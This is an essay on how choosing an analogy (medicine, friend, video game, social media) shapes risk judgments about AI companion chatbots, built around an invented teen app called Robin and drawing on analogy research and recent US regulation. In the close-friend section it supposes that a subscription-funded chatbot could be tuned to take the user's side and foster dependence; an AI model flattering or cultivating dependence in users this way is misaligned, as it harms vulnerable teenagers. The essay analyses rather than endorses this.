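# How the choice of analogy shapes judgments about the risks of new AI products

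## What it means to judge a new AI product by analogy

Judging a new AI product by analogy means drawing conclusions about it from something more familiar that it resembles. Parents, journalists, legislators and judges all do this because a newly released product has no record of its own. A parent who thinks of a chatbot as a kind of calculator will worry about wrong answers, while one who thinks of it as a stranger in the child's bedroom will worry about the child's safety and who gave the chatbot access. People use the analogy to decide which harms to expect, which past cases to consider and who should be held responsible for any damage, often before anyone has studied the product.

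Analogies can influence judgments most when many people already use a product but researchers still know little about its effects. This is true of companion chatbots, which people use for a continuing social or emotional relationship. J. B. Branch's *AI Companions Are Not Your Teen's Friend*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology* whose title rejects one analogy, cites a Common Sense Media survey of more than a thousand US teenagers in which 72% had used a companion chatbot at least once. Legal scholars have not agreed on a replacement analogy, and the Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions* (2026) collects several proposals. Clare Huntington draws on the ways family law deals with abuse, neglect and unequal power in close relationships. Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero draws on the treatment of defective goods and wants courts to hear claims over bad design and missing warnings. Carolyn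 Wheeler wants the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices in the US, to oversee therapy chatbots.

### One app and six comparisons

In an invented app for 16-year-olds, the user talks to a chatbot called Robin, which remembers past conversations and writes to the user first. On Monday afternoon, Robin might ask a user whether she has made up with the friend she quarrelled with on Friday. The table shows what tends to follow when people liken this app to each of six familiar things.

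| Robin is like… | Harms people look for | Who must prove safety | Who answers for harm | Remedy that seems natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| office software | Wrong output, lost or leaked data | Nobody before sale; a customer who complains must show a defect | The vendor, within the contract; the user, for misuse | A fix or a refund |
| a friend | Bad influence, betrayal, less time for other people | Nobody | The friend; parents, for supervision | Limiting or ending the friendship |
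| a therapist | Bad advice, missed signs of suicide risk, broken confidences | The therapist, who needs a licence to practise | The therapist | Licensing, discipline, a duty to refer |
| a medicine | Side effects, dependence, overdose | The maker, before sale | The maker | Trials, approval, recall |
| a video game | Too many hours, unsuitable content, overspending | Nobody before release, though publishers obtain age ratings | Parents, with information from the publisher | Age ratings, time limits, parental controls |
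| social media | Compulsive use, harmful posts, contact with strangers | Nobody before launch; injured users must prove harm in court | The platform, for its design; users, for their posts | Age limits, bans on addictive features, lawsuits |

The entries are simplified and mostly follow American rules and habits, but the differences between them are large. The same code produces Robin's Monday message in every case, yet the message is a reminder if the app is office software and a kindness if it is a friend. From a therapist, it might be good follow-up care or a crossed boundary. On the medicine analogy, it is an extra dose that nobody asked for, and on the social media analogy, it is a notification meant to bring the user back.

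The friend row also leaves open who is to blame for a cruel remark. People can hold a human friend to account, but Robin cannot pay damages or feel ashamed, so the blame has to fall on the company, the parents or nobody.

The sharpest contrast in the table concerns proof of safety. Bernstein (2026), in *From bans to recalls*, points out that a drug maker must complete laboratory, animal and human testing and win FDA approval before selling a drug, while information technology companies usually launch products without testing them for harm. Bernstein wants companion chatbots to be held to a standard closer to the one for drugs. Their makers would have to show before launch that a bot keeps within its guardrails, does not foster excessive use and does not displace human relationships, and regulators could recall bots already on the market. Current law does not ensure this, because US regulators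 count software as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. A company that sells Robin for companionship is therefore outside the rule, however much Robin affects its users' health.

New York law already has a category for products like Robin. *Section 1700* of the state's General Business Law (2025) defines an "AI companion" as a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. Robin fits this definition almost exactly. The definition excludes systems that companies design and market mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance. That boundary now matters more because in October 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed another law, which bans a dozen "unsafe" companion features for users under 18 from 1 January 2027, as Levy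 (2026) reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. According to a summary of the bill by the law firm Fox Rothschild, those features include unprompted emotional questions and the use of personal matters learned more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. Robin does both, so its maker could not lawfully offer those features to the 16-year-olds it built them for. A homework planner that also remembers its users and messages them first might fall under the exception for efficiency and research tools.

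Under the version of the bill that Senator Gonzalez introduced in January 2026, *An Act to amend the general business law*, courts would presume that a chatbot had caused or contributed to an injury if it had encouraged the self-harm that followed, and the company would have to show otherwise.

*Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being* (Cooper, Guridi et al., 2026) offers some evidence that experts worry about different risks when the analogy changes. The researchers interviewed 24 specialists in health technology, policy, ethics and clinical care about chatbots that people use for mental well-being without a clinician, and read more than 100 policy documents. The early interviews produced little agreement, and the health policy experts didn't see why they had been asked. But everyone understood the idea that some of these tools resemble nutritional supplements and others resemble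 over-the-counter drugs. For a drug-like tool, the experts put safety, effectiveness and equal access first. For a supplement-like tool, they cared much less about whether it worked and much more about whether people would use it in place of clinical care or of family and friends.

However, these experts sorted tools by what each one promises and to whom, so the change of analogy partly followed a real difference between products. A company therefore has some power to choose the analogy applied to its product by promising little.

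### Source, target and the differences that count

In any such comparison, the familiar thing is the *source* and the product being judged is the *target*. The *mapping* matches parts and relations in one to those in the other. If the source is a medicine and the target is Robin, conversation corresponds to the drug, hours per week to the dose, growing loneliness to a side effect, and the company to the manufacturer. Some parts have no counterpart, such as the prescriber, because nobody prescribes Robin.

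A *disanalogy* is a difference between source and target that bears on the conclusion. Medicines have a taste and Robin doesn't, but that has no bearing on safety. A difference that does matter is that Robin's replies depend on what the user writes, while every packet of a medicine holds the same substance. A trial of Robin on one group of teenagers would therefore reveal less about the next group than a trial of a medicine would. Because supplements and drugs are fixed products and chatbots are interactive, Cooper and colleagues looked to services for two more sources, the primary care provider and the yoga instructor.

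Much of the public argument over chatbots is about which disanalogies matter. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, objects in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) to applying social media rules to chatbots, because it considers the two kinds of platform vastly different. They do differ, but a difference can justify stricter rules as well as looser ones. On social media, other users write most of the harmful posts, whereas the company's own system generates every message from Robin. That seems like a reason to hold Robin's maker to a stricter standard than a social network. So anyone who objects to an analogy by pointing out a difference also has to say which conclusion the difference weakens.

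### Wording, argument and estimate

People use the word "analogy" for three activities that call for different checks, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

Sometimes people make a comparison through word choice alone, without arguing for it. Calling Robin a "companion", or its stored text a "memory", uses a metaphor. Such metaphors are common. For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng and colleagues asked a nationally representative US sample for their own metaphors for AI, collected more than 12,000 answers over twelve months, and sorted them into 20 dominant metaphors. The choice of noun can also shift responsibility without anyone arguing for the shift. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, a review of recent studies, describes a 2025 paper on radiology in which Ursin, Fürholzer and Salloch argue that calling an AI system an "assistant" or "ally" lets responsibility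 move away from the radiologist, while "tool" keeps it there. This is an ethical argument about words, not a measurement of what radiologists do, but it gives a reason to check where a product's label places responsibility.

When an analogy is used as an argument, its reasoning is explicit, so a reader can check whether the similarities are the ones that matter. *Reducing the Potential Harms of AI Companions*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that no responsible society would let unlicensed therapists counsel children in secret or let companies test unapproved drugs on teenagers, yet AI companions reach teenagers without safety testing. The article supports a federal ban on emotionally immersive companions for minors. A reader may object that neither comparison leads directly to a permanent ban, since teenagers do see therapists and take medicines once the therapist is licensed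 and the drug is approved. The comparisons support keeping Robin away from minors until its maker has passed some test, which is close to what Bernstein means by a recall.

The last activity is estimating how likely an outcome is. A *reference class* is the set of past cases to which someone assigns a new case to make that estimate, and the *base rate* is how often the outcome occurred in that set. Suppose an insurer wants to estimate the chance that Robin's maker will have to withdraw it for safety reasons within five years. The insurer could count withdrawals among social apps for teenagers, medicines for adolescents or all chatbots, and would probably get a different base rate from each. Robin belongs to many classes, and nothing about the app makes one of them the correct choice.

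Comparing a chatbot to a medicine can support a sound argument about what its maker should do, even if it gives a poor estimate of how often the chatbot harms people. Perhaps Robin's maker should test it before selling it, as drug makers do, even if chatbots injure people far less or far more often than drugs do. Someone who calls Robin a "companion" merely because they like the word has given no reason to expect its risks to be those of ordinary friendship.

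Some comparisons are not judgments by analogy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of writing that compares AI to nuclear technology, found that authors often use the comparison for purposes that do not depend on the two being similar. Differences between reactors and software do not refute those uses, though they do refute, or at least weaken, a prediction that what worked for one will work for the other.

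### Maas's survey of 55 analogies

The broadest catalogue of comparisons for AI is Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (2023), which the Institute for Law & AI published. Maas treats "metaphor" and "analogy" as nearly interchangeable, since research in cognitive science suggests that people process them in similar ways. The survey lists 55 framings and notes beside each what it tends to bring to a policymaker's attention. They fall under five themes:

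- **Essence**, or what AI is: a black box, a brain, an alien, ordinary software.
- **Operation**, or how it works: an agent, an evolutionary process, a "stochastic parrot" that strings words together without understanding them.
- **Relation**, or how people stand towards it: a tool, an animal, a slave, humanity's own creation.
- **Function**, or what people use it for: a companion, an adviser, a weapon, a substitute for labour.
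- **Impact**, or its unintended effects: a pollutant, a source of legal uncertainty, a driver of catastrophic risk.

Robin's six comparisons only partly match this atlas. The friend and the therapist are close to "companion" and "advisor", which Maas lists under function, and office software is close to "tool". Medicines, video games and social media do not appear as sources among the 55. Maas says the list is not exhaustive, and most of it concerns AI as a technology, whereas a person judging an app on a teenager's phone compares it with other products. The entry for "companion" also shows how an analogy directs attention. It lists privacy, excessive trust, deception and human dignity, but not compulsive use, which someone starting from social media would put first.

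Maas argues that analogies influence five stages of a society's response to a technology. The first is invention. Calling the electric car a "computer on wheels" reportedly helped keep engineers interested after General Motors cancelled its EV1. The second is the study of a technology's effects, where a comparison influences which disciplines take an interest. The third is setting the regulatory agenda. Vivid accounts of injuries helped the campaigns against blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines, though this approach later did less for the campaign against "killer robots". The fourth is making policy. People who call AI a "product" turn to product safety law, which does little to address risks during development or damage to fundamental rights. The fifth is how legislators write laws and how courts apply them. Artists suing the makers of image generators have described the software as a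 collage tool, while others compare it to an art inspector who takes measurements.

At the first stage, the analogy can shape the product itself as well as how people see it. Robin has a name and a memory, and it often writes to users first. A design team that had pictured a reference book would probably not have built those features. The designers may therefore have made Robin like a friend before any regulator asks whether it is like one.

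Much of the evidence for this influence consists of cases in which an analogy and an outcome occurred together. For example, the US military described "cyberspace" as a domain of conflict like land or sea, and the country created a Cyber Command. But a military that wanted a larger role in network security would have had good reason to choose that word, so we can't separate the metaphor's effect from that of any such ambition. Maas also cites a 2011 experiment in which people read about crime as either a "beast" or a "virus". Readers of the virus version leaned more towards public health measures, but a majority in both groups still preferred law and order.

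Maas does not try to find the best analogy. He writes that in some sense an analogy "cannot be 'wrong'", only more tenuous, or more or less suitable for a given purpose or set of values. This is sensible for a comparison taken as a whole, since a school choosing software and a court awarding damages need to know different things about Robin and need not use the same analogy. But Maas also warns that analogies can mislead by missing a key trait of a technology or by attributing traits it does not have, and those are factual errors. Even if "Robin is like a friend" may be neither true nor false, the prediction that Robin will put the user's interests ahead of the company's, as a friend would, can turn out false.

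So suitability cannot be the only test. Some changes of analogy reveal a fact about the product that the previous analogy had hidden, while others change only how people feel about it. Only the first kind gives anyone a reason to revise a judgment, though both may lead people to do so in practice. That leaves the questions of when the choice of analogy changes people's judgments about a new AI product and when it should.

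## How an analogy carries conclusions to a new product

An analogy should change a judgment about a product only when there is some reason to expect the conclusion to hold for the product as well as for the familiar thing. Textbooks set out the reasoning as a schema, with S for the source and T for the target:

1. S has features A, B and C.
2. S also has feature H.
3. T has features A, B and C.
4. So T probably has H.

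Let S be a sleeping pill and T be Robin. Both bring quick relief, both cost money every month, and people use both mostly at night. Some sleeping pills are habit-forming, so by the schema Robin probably is too. That may well be true, but the monthly cost and the hour of use don't support it, even though they count as much as the quick relief in the schema.

One possible repair is to count shared properties. The philosopher John Stuart Mill held that if two things agree in nine of their ten known properties, the chance that they agree in any further property is 0.9. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains why this fails. There is no settled way to count properties. Robin's memory, for example, could be one feature or a separate feature for each kind of fact it stores. Whoever makes the list also chooses what goes on it, so an advocate will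 fill it with similarities and a critic with differences. Some similarities also give no support to a conclusion, however many there are. For example, "has the same colour as" among swans obeys the same logical rules as "has the same length as" among line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody would conclude that line segments of the same length do.

A few similarities can support a conclusion better than many if they are likely to be connected to the feature being predicted. In 1785 Thomas Reid observed that the other planets, like the Earth, orbit the sun, take their light from it and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. Reid thought it "not unreasonable" that they had inhabitants too, but these similarities do little to explain why the Earth has inhabitants. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann gave mice a new compound, chemically similar to morphine,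 and saw their tails curl into an S, a reaction previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann guessed that the compound would also relieve pain, and tests on animals and then on people showed that it did. The curled tail was a good clue because morphine might curl a mouse's tail and dull pain through the same mechanism.

### How people fill in the missing parts

People draw conclusions from analogies quickly and without being told how. *Structure-Mapping*, by the psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983), proposes that they carry over relations, which hold between things ("revolves around"), rather than attributes, which belong to a single thing ("is yellow"). People who hear that an atom is like the solar system conclude that the electron revolves around the nucleus, as a planet does around the sun, but not that the nucleus is yellow. Similarly, a battery is like a reservoir because both store energy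 and release it to do work, whether or not either is a cylinder.

People carry over only some relations. The sun is both heavier and hotter than the planets, but when people compare the atom to the solar system, they infer only that the nucleus is heavier than the electrons. Gentner attributes this to weight being part of a connected system, while heat is not. In that system, the masses, the attraction between the bodies, the distance between them and the orbit all depend on one another. Gentner calls this preference for connected sets of relations the *systematicity principle*. In one supporting study, people wrote down what comparisons such as "A cigarette is like a time bomb" meant to them. They wrote mainly about relations, and they gave the highest aptness ratings to the comparisons for which they had written the most relations.

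When part of the source matches the target, people project onto the target whatever else is connected to that part in the source and missing from the target. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, calls these projections *candidate inferences*. Suppose a mother knows that her daughter feels lonely, opens Robin and feels better. If she then hears someone compare Robin to a sleeping pill, she can match those steps to lying awake, taking a pill and falling asleep. She also knows that people can end up needing a second pill, so she may now expect something similar from Robin, even if the speaker never says or argues that Robin is habit-forming.

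According to Gentner, people may then check a candidate inference by asking whether the matching is consistent, whether the inference contradicts anything they know about the target and, if they have a goal, whether it bears on that goal. The check against known facts is weak for a new product, because people know little that could contradict the inference. But comparison also helps people notice differences between things that play the same role on the two sides. A parent who has matched Robin's maker to a drug maker can more easily notice that only the drug maker needed approval before selling.

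A well-connected analogy can still support the wrong conclusion. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is frozen today but was probably warmer billions of years ago. Present-day Mars is therefore the closer match to Antarctica, so the systematicity principle would favour life on Mars now over life in the past. But cold makes life less likely, so the closer match gives the worse prediction. The Stanford entry uses this case to argue that connectedness is at best a fallible sign of a good analogy. Gentner's 1983 paper also separates how people interpret an analogy, which its rules cover, from whether they should accept it.

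### If Saddam is Hitler, who is George Bush?

Holyoak and Thagard, in *The Analogical Mind* (1997), describe three pressures on how people match a source to a target: similarity, structure and purpose. People prefer to match things that resemble each other. They also prefer to give each thing one counterpart and to match related things in the source with related things in the target. What they want from the comparison also affects the match. People can relax any of these preferences to satisfy the others.

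Holyoak and Thagard illustrate how purpose affects an analogy with an experiment that used two soap-opera plots. In one, a professor named Peter employs an assistant and is in love with her. Someone predicting a storyline about work should match Peter to a boss in the other soap opera, while someone predicting a romance should match him to a character who is pursuing somebody. In Robin's case, a parent setting a bedtime rule has reason to match hours of chat to doses of a medicine. A legislator deciding who pays for injuries can ignore the hours and match the company to the medicine's manufacturer.

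The clearest evidence on structure comes from the 1991 Gulf War, when supporters of military action compared Saddam Hussein to Hitler. In *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, Spellman and Holyoak (1992) examined what else people accept when they accept that comparison. During the first two days of the war, they asked students at the University of California, Los Angeles, to suppose that someone says "Hussein is analogous to Hitler". Whether or not they agreed, the students were to write down the most natural Second World War match for Iraq, the United States, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and President George Bush.

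The question has more than one reasonable answer. If the United States corresponds to itself in the earlier war, Bush corresponds to Franklin Roosevelt. But the United States entered that war late, and Britain, under Churchill, had led the early resistance to Hitler, so Bush could also correspond to Churchill. The table shows the answers of the 42 students included in the analysis.

| | The US of 1991 is the wartime US | The US of 1991 is Britain |
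|---|---|---|
| Bush is Roosevelt | 21 | 2 |
| Bush is Churchill | 6 | 13 |

The students disagreed about who Bush was, but 81% of them matched him and the United States to a leader and that leader's own country. Their choice for the United States also affected their choice for Saudi Arabia. Of the students who matched the United States to itself and named a counterpart for Saudi Arabia, half chose Britain (8 of 16). None of the 7 who had already used Britain for the United States chose it again for Saudi Arabia, and most of them chose France.

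In a second experiment, Spellman and Holyoak first gave each of 76 students one of four short histories of the Second World War. All four were accurate, but each stressed different people and countries. Students who read about Churchill and Britain tended to match Bush with Churchill and the United States with Britain, while those who read about Roosevelt and the United States tended to choose that pair. Two of the histories stressed one country's leader and the other country's role, for example Churchill's leadership and American supplies. Students who read these mostly still matched Bush with the leader the text stressed, then matched the United States with that leader's country. Of the 50 students whose answers the researchers could use, 88% kept leader and country together.

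So a slanted but truthful account of the source can change how people see the target, even if it never mentions the target. For example, introducing the medicine analogy by describing doctors and patients may lead listeners to ask who is supervising Robin's users, while describing drug companies may lead them to ask what the maker knew.

The study measured which matches people made but did not test whether those matches changed anyone's support for the war. It also left out many students. Of the 122 who attempted the first task, 39 named no counterpart for Bush, and the researchers attributed much of this to the students' limited knowledge of the Second World War. Many people who hear an analogy may therefore be unable to work out the matches, though they could still come away with the impression that Saddam was dangerous.

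### Hesse's table and Bartha's two requirements

Philosophers have asked when an analogy deserves belief. In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), Mary Hesse set out analogies in two columns, and Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, repeats the simplest example, about whether anyone lives on the Moon. In plainer words, it runs:

| The Earth | The Moon |
|---|---|
| Is round | Is round |
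| Has an atmosphere | Has none |
| Has people living on it | ? |

The known likenesses, here the round shape, make up the *positive analogy*. The known differences, here the atmosphere, make up the *negative analogy*. The *neutral analogy* is everything that holds of the source and might or might not hold of the target, and the conclusion always comes from this group. The example has one likeness and one difference, but the difference is decisive because humans need air to breathe and do not need their planet to be round.

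That judgment depends on reading down the Earth column as well as across the rows. Hesse required such a causal link within the source, between the shared features and the feature to be inferred. She also required some observable likeness between the source and the target, and rejected any analogy in which the target was known to lack an essential feature of the source. The causal requirement excludes the monthly cost and the hour of use from the sleeping-pill argument, because neither makes a pill habit-forming.

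The Stanford entry, also by Paul Bartha, argues that these conditions are too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and the noise it made. Metal points attracted the fluid, so Franklin expected them to attract lightning too, and proposed an experiment to find out. He knew of no cause that tied the twelve properties to this attraction, but the argument was still good because the properties had gone together so regularly. Whether a difference matters also depends on the conclusion being drawn. The Moon's lack of an atmosphere is relevant to whether people live there, but not to whether it casts a round shadow.

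Bartha's own account, which the book *By Parallel Reasoning* (2009) develops, keeps the idea of a link and loosens what may count as one. A good argument by analogy has to meet two requirements:

- **Prior association.** The argument states a clear connection, within the source, between the shared features and the conclusion.
- **Potential for generalisation.** There is reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target, and no known difference breaks it.

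The connection between the shared feature and the conclusion can be a cause, a strong correlation, a mathematical proof or a legal reason. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932) the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a consumer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer, partly because the consumer had no chance to examine the contents first. A later court applied the same principle to a firm whose careless repairs had caused a lift to collapse. Another court refused to apply it to a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to inspect the crane and knew about its defects. The reason for the rule was therefore missing, even though a crane resembles a lift at least as much as a bottle of ginger beer does.

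Bartha's requirements also change the last line of the schema. An argument that meets them shows that the conclusion is plausible enough to investigate, but not how probable it is. The Stanford entry concedes that this standard may still be too permissive. That worry is more pressing for a new product, because the second requirement is only that no *known* difference breaks the link. When a product has just come out, people know of few differences because nobody has looked for them yet.

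In a 2020 paper, Bartha agrees with the philosopher John Norton that no universal formula separates good analogies from bad ones. The two requirements therefore tell a critic what to ask for, and the answers have to come from facts about the source and the target. (Turning them into a working procedure is a task for the section on methods.)

### Robin as a habit-forming medicine

Suppose the source of the analogy is a sedative that a doctor prescribes for anxiety and that some patients find hard to give up. Suppose also that Robin's users say a chat eases their loneliness but that the loneliness comes back by the next evening.

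| Sedative | Robin | Part of the analogy |
|---|---|---|
| A tablet soon eases anxiety | A chat soon eases loneliness | Positive |
| The anxiety returns when the tablet wears off | The loneliness returns after the chat | Positive |
| The patient takes another tablet | The user opens the app again | Positive |
| A chemical acts on the nervous system | The user reads and writes messages | Negative |
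| The tablet stays in its packet until someone takes it | Robin writes to the user first | Negative |
| Over time some patients need more and struggle to stop | ? | Neutral |

The conclusion is that some users will need Robin more and more and struggle to stop using it. To judge the argument, we need to know why patients come to depend on the sedative.

Part of the reason is chemical. The body adapts to the drug, so the same tablet has less effect and the patient feels ill without it. Robin puts nothing into the bloodstream, so this explanation doesn't apply to it, and the analogy gives no reason to expect physical withdrawal symptoms. Defenders of companion apps are likely to point out this difference, and they are right to object to this version of the argument.

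However, habit is also part of the reason. Because the tablet brings quick relief, the patient reaches for it sooner the next time and gets less practice at slower ways of coping. This process doesn't require a chemical. If chatting with Robin is easier than ringing a friend, a lonely teenager may ring her friends less often, and after some months she may have fewer friends to ring. The analogy therefore makes it plausible that some users will turn to Robin more and more while their loneliness when they aren't using it gets worse, which is a narrower conclusion than "Robin is addictive".

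The remaining difference in the table strengthens this conclusion. Robin can prompt people to use it by starting conversations, which a tablet cannot do. Robin's maker could switch off these unprompted messages at any time, whereas a sedative's pull comes largely from its chemistry, which nobody can change once the patient has the tablets. Someone who extends the medicine analogy to prescriptions and dosage limits might overlook this design change, which would do more good.

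### Robin as a close friend

Now let the source be a close friend of the same 16-year-old user, and suppose that Robin's maker earns its money from monthly subscriptions.

| Close friend | Robin | Part of the analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Remembers Friday's quarrel | Stores what the user wrote about it | Positive |
| Asks on Monday whether the two have made up | Sends a message asking the same thing | Positive |
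| Answers what she actually said | Produces replies that depend on what she writes | Positive |
| Gives up time that could go to other people | Can talk to every user at once | Negative |
| Gains nothing from keeping her dependent | Its maker earns more if she keeps subscribing | Negative |
| Gives advice that serves her, even when she won't like it | ? | Neutral |

The conclusion is that she can safely confide in Robin and act on its advice. This table looks more convincing than the medicine table because Robin has a name, uses a friendly tone and asks the right questions. Robin's designers deliberately added those likenesses, which is a reason to give them little weight.

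A good friend wants things to go well for her, so the friend will tell her that she started the quarrel. That concern is the link inside the source. The three likenesses do not produce good advice by themselves, because a manipulative acquaintance could also remember the quarrel, ask about it and answer what she said. So the argument works only if something in Robin leads to good advice as the friend's concern does, and the subscription is a reason to doubt that. If telling her that she was in the wrong makes her more likely to cancel, the maker has a motive to have Robin take her side.

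This difference casts doubt on the conclusion but doesn't refute it. A company could train Robin to give unwelcome advice, and might profit from a reputation for it. But then the evidence for trusting Robin would be how the company had trained and tested it, and the comparison with a friend would add nothing to that evidence.

The friend analogy also has no counterpart for the company, which the medicine analogy matches to the manufacturer. In the computer model that Spellman and Holyoak used for their study, things without a counterpart may stay unmatched. Similarly, someone who thinks of Robin as a friend could easily leave out the company behind it.

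The friend analogy better supports another conclusion, that talking to Robin will make the user less lonely. If a friend's company helps because the user feels listened to, replies that fit what she wrote might have the same effect. But if it helps because the friend could have been elsewhere and chose to be with her, Robin cannot offer that, since it never has to choose between users. Which explanation is right depends on how friendship relieves loneliness, which nobody can learn by examining Robin.

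The medicine analogy makes it plausible that regular users will be lonelier after six months, while the friend analogy, on the more generous reading, makes it plausible that they will be less lonely. Each prediction rests on a link that no known difference clearly breaks, so both are worth testing, but the analogies can't settle which is right. Measuring loneliness over those six months in users and in similar teenagers without the app would be a much better guide.

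### Is a good analogy only a disguised rule?

If an analogy needs a stated link that also holds in the target, the link can start to look like a general rule, and the source can start to look unnecessary. The medicine argument seems to rest on a rule such as "anything that relieves distress quickly and briefly tends to become a habit". Robin relieves distress quickly and briefly, so the conclusion follows from that rule without any mention of medicines.

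The objection goes back to Aristotle, who analysed the argument that because the Thebans' war against their neighbours, the Phocians, was evil, it would be evil for Athens to fight its neighbour Thebes. The argument relies on the general claim that fighting neighbours is evil. Anyone who already accepts that claim doesn't need the example of the Phocians to reach the conclusion about Athens.

One reply is that people can know what a result depends on without knowing the result. The Stanford entry gives the example of a used car whose value to a particular buyer is determined by its year, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history. The buyer then knows that two cars alike in all those respects are worth the same, but not how much either is worth. To value the second car, the buyer still has to know the value of the first, so the source of the analogy supplies information the buyer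 didn't already have.

People often reason well by analogy before they have any rule, and they seldom have one for a new product. Nobody has a list of everything that decides whether an app becomes a habit, for example. Researchers test drugs on animals without knowing every feature that might matter, partly to catch reactions that no theory predicted. Schaumann had no law connecting curled tails with pain relief. In his review of *By Parallel Reasoning*, Kenny Easwaran writes that arguments by analogy are much weaker than deductive or statistical ones, and that people typically use them on subjects they do not yet understand well enough for anything stronger.

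People may even learn the rule by making the comparison. Holyoak and Thagard describe a two-year-old whose mother used to kiss his bumps to make them better. When she said her hand hurt, he kissed it. Holyoak and Thagard assume he had not yet worked out a rule about kisses and pain, and suggest he may have learned one by doing this. In research described in Gentner's 2025 overview, comparing two cases made their common structure easier to notice, and both children and adults sometimes kept that structure as a general idea for later use.

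Still, the objection is useful to anyone checking an analogy, because a link written as a rule is easier to criticize. A hot bath also relieves distress quickly and briefly, yet few people struggle to give up baths. So the rule about quick relief is too broad, and whoever defends the medicine analogy has to name something that Robin and the sedative share and the bath lacks. Perhaps Robin and the sedative replace slower remedies, such as therapy or making friends, while a bath does not. Researchers could test whether Robin's users stop seeking those remedies.

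## How one analogy gets picked over the others

An argument by analogy is good only if what the two things share supports the conclusion, but people rarely check this when they choose a comparison. When a father finds Robin on his daughter's phone, he may think of a sedative, a friend or a video game, perhaps because of Robin's name or a news story he read that morning. He starts drawing conclusions from that comparison without testing the others. Researchers in psychology and marketing have found several reasons why the comparison that comes to mind is often not the one that fits best.

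### Reminders with no bearing on the question

A detail that is irrelevant to a decision can still bring a past case to mind. In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich asked 14 sportswriters in one study and 18 college football coaches in another to rate invented college players from written descriptions. Some descriptions compared the player with a current professional in the same position, although the comparison was irrelevant to the player's ability. The sportswriters and coaches rated those players higher.

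In a third study, Gilovich asked 42 political science students how to resolve an invented international crisis that shared irrelevant details with either the Second World War or Vietnam. Many Americans take the Second World War to show that giving way to an aggressor leads to a worse war later, and Vietnam to show that a distant intervention can turn into a long defeat. The students' recommendations changed depending on which war the details resembled.

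The groups were small, and the football result has another possible explanation. Coaches may take a comparison with a professional as a hint that the writer thought well of the player. This explains the crisis result less well, because a passing reminder of a war is a much vaguer hint about what to do.

Many of Robin's features could act as irrelevant reminders. Its speech bubbles look like those in the app a teenager uses to message her friends, and a leaf on its icon would make it look like a meditation app. Neither feature indicates whether users struggle to stop using Robin, but parents see these features first, and the company can change them in an afternoon.

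### The first label

People tend to keep the first comparison they hear, even when another is equally fair. Moreau, Markman and Lehmann studied this in *What Is It?* (2001) using the digital camera, which none of the 40 students in a preliminary test had used or seen. A digital camera takes pictures like a film camera and feeds them into a computer like a scanner, so both comparisons were plausible.

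The researchers made two advertisements with the same photograph and main text. One had the headline "Picture Your World!" and compared the product to a camera, while the other had "Scan Your World!" and compared it to a scanner. All 128 students saw both advertisements in random order, for 45 seconds each. The students also marked on the floor plan of an electronics shop where they would go first to find the product. Some did this after seeing one advertisement and others after seeing both.

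A second experiment, with 83 students, followed the same procedure, but each advertisement now stated its comparison explicitly. It said either that students could take pictures as they would with a camera or that they could process pictures as they would with a scanner. The table shows how many students went to the camera department. In the first experiment, every student chose either cameras or computers.

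| | Camera advertisement first | Scanner advertisement first |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, asked after one advertisement | 74% | 32% |
| Experiment 1, asked after both | 59% | 35% |
| Experiment 2, asked after one advertisement | 66% | 25% |
| Experiment 2, asked after both | 57% | 31% |

In the second row, everyone had the same information and the second advertisement was fresher in their minds, but the first still had more influence. Moreau and colleagues' explanation is that when people hear "camera", they give the new product the properties of a camera, such as a button that opens a shutter. By the time they hear "scanner", the product they have in mind has little in common with one. In Gentner's terms, the candidate inferences from the first source interfere with the second.

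Spelling out the comparisons may have helped a little. In the second experiment, the order no longer made a statistically significant difference to students who had seen both advertisements. But the gap between the two groups was 26 percentage points, up from 24 in the first experiment, and the sample was smaller. Moreau and colleagues accept that this result alone doesn't show an improvement.

The evidence comes from the picture quality that students expected. Each student chose one of three prints of a flowering tree, from blurred (scored 1) to sharp (scored 3), as their best guess at the product's quality. In the first experiment, students who had put the product among the cameras averaged about 1.8, while those who had put it among the computers averaged about 1.4. In the second, the difference disappeared among students who had chosen a department before seeing the second advertisement,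 which suggests that the second comparison had also affected their expectations.

The random order of the advertisements caused the difference in where students looked for the product. The evidence that the category then changed their expectations is weaker, because students chose the category themselves. Someone who already thought digital pictures were low quality may have been more likely to call the product a computer accessory.

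Robin's first label might come from an app store. A mother who finds it under "education" may keep thinking of it as homework help, even after her daughter has stopped mentioning homework and started telling it about her friends.

### One category at a time

People sometimes know that a thing could belong to more than one category but still base their predictions about it on only one. Gregory Murphy and Brian Ross reported this in 1994, and *Reasoning with uncertain categories*, by Murphy, Chen and Ross, explains it with a simple version of the task.

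Participants look at pictures that several children have made with a drawing program. Federico has drawn seven squares, four striped and three black, and Cyrus has drawn four squares. (The real experiments used colours instead of patterns.) The researchers then mention a new square and ask which child drew it, how likely that is and what pattern it has. Federico is more likely to have drawn it, and most of his squares are striped. But he and Cyrus together drew more black squares than striped ones, so "black" is the better answer.

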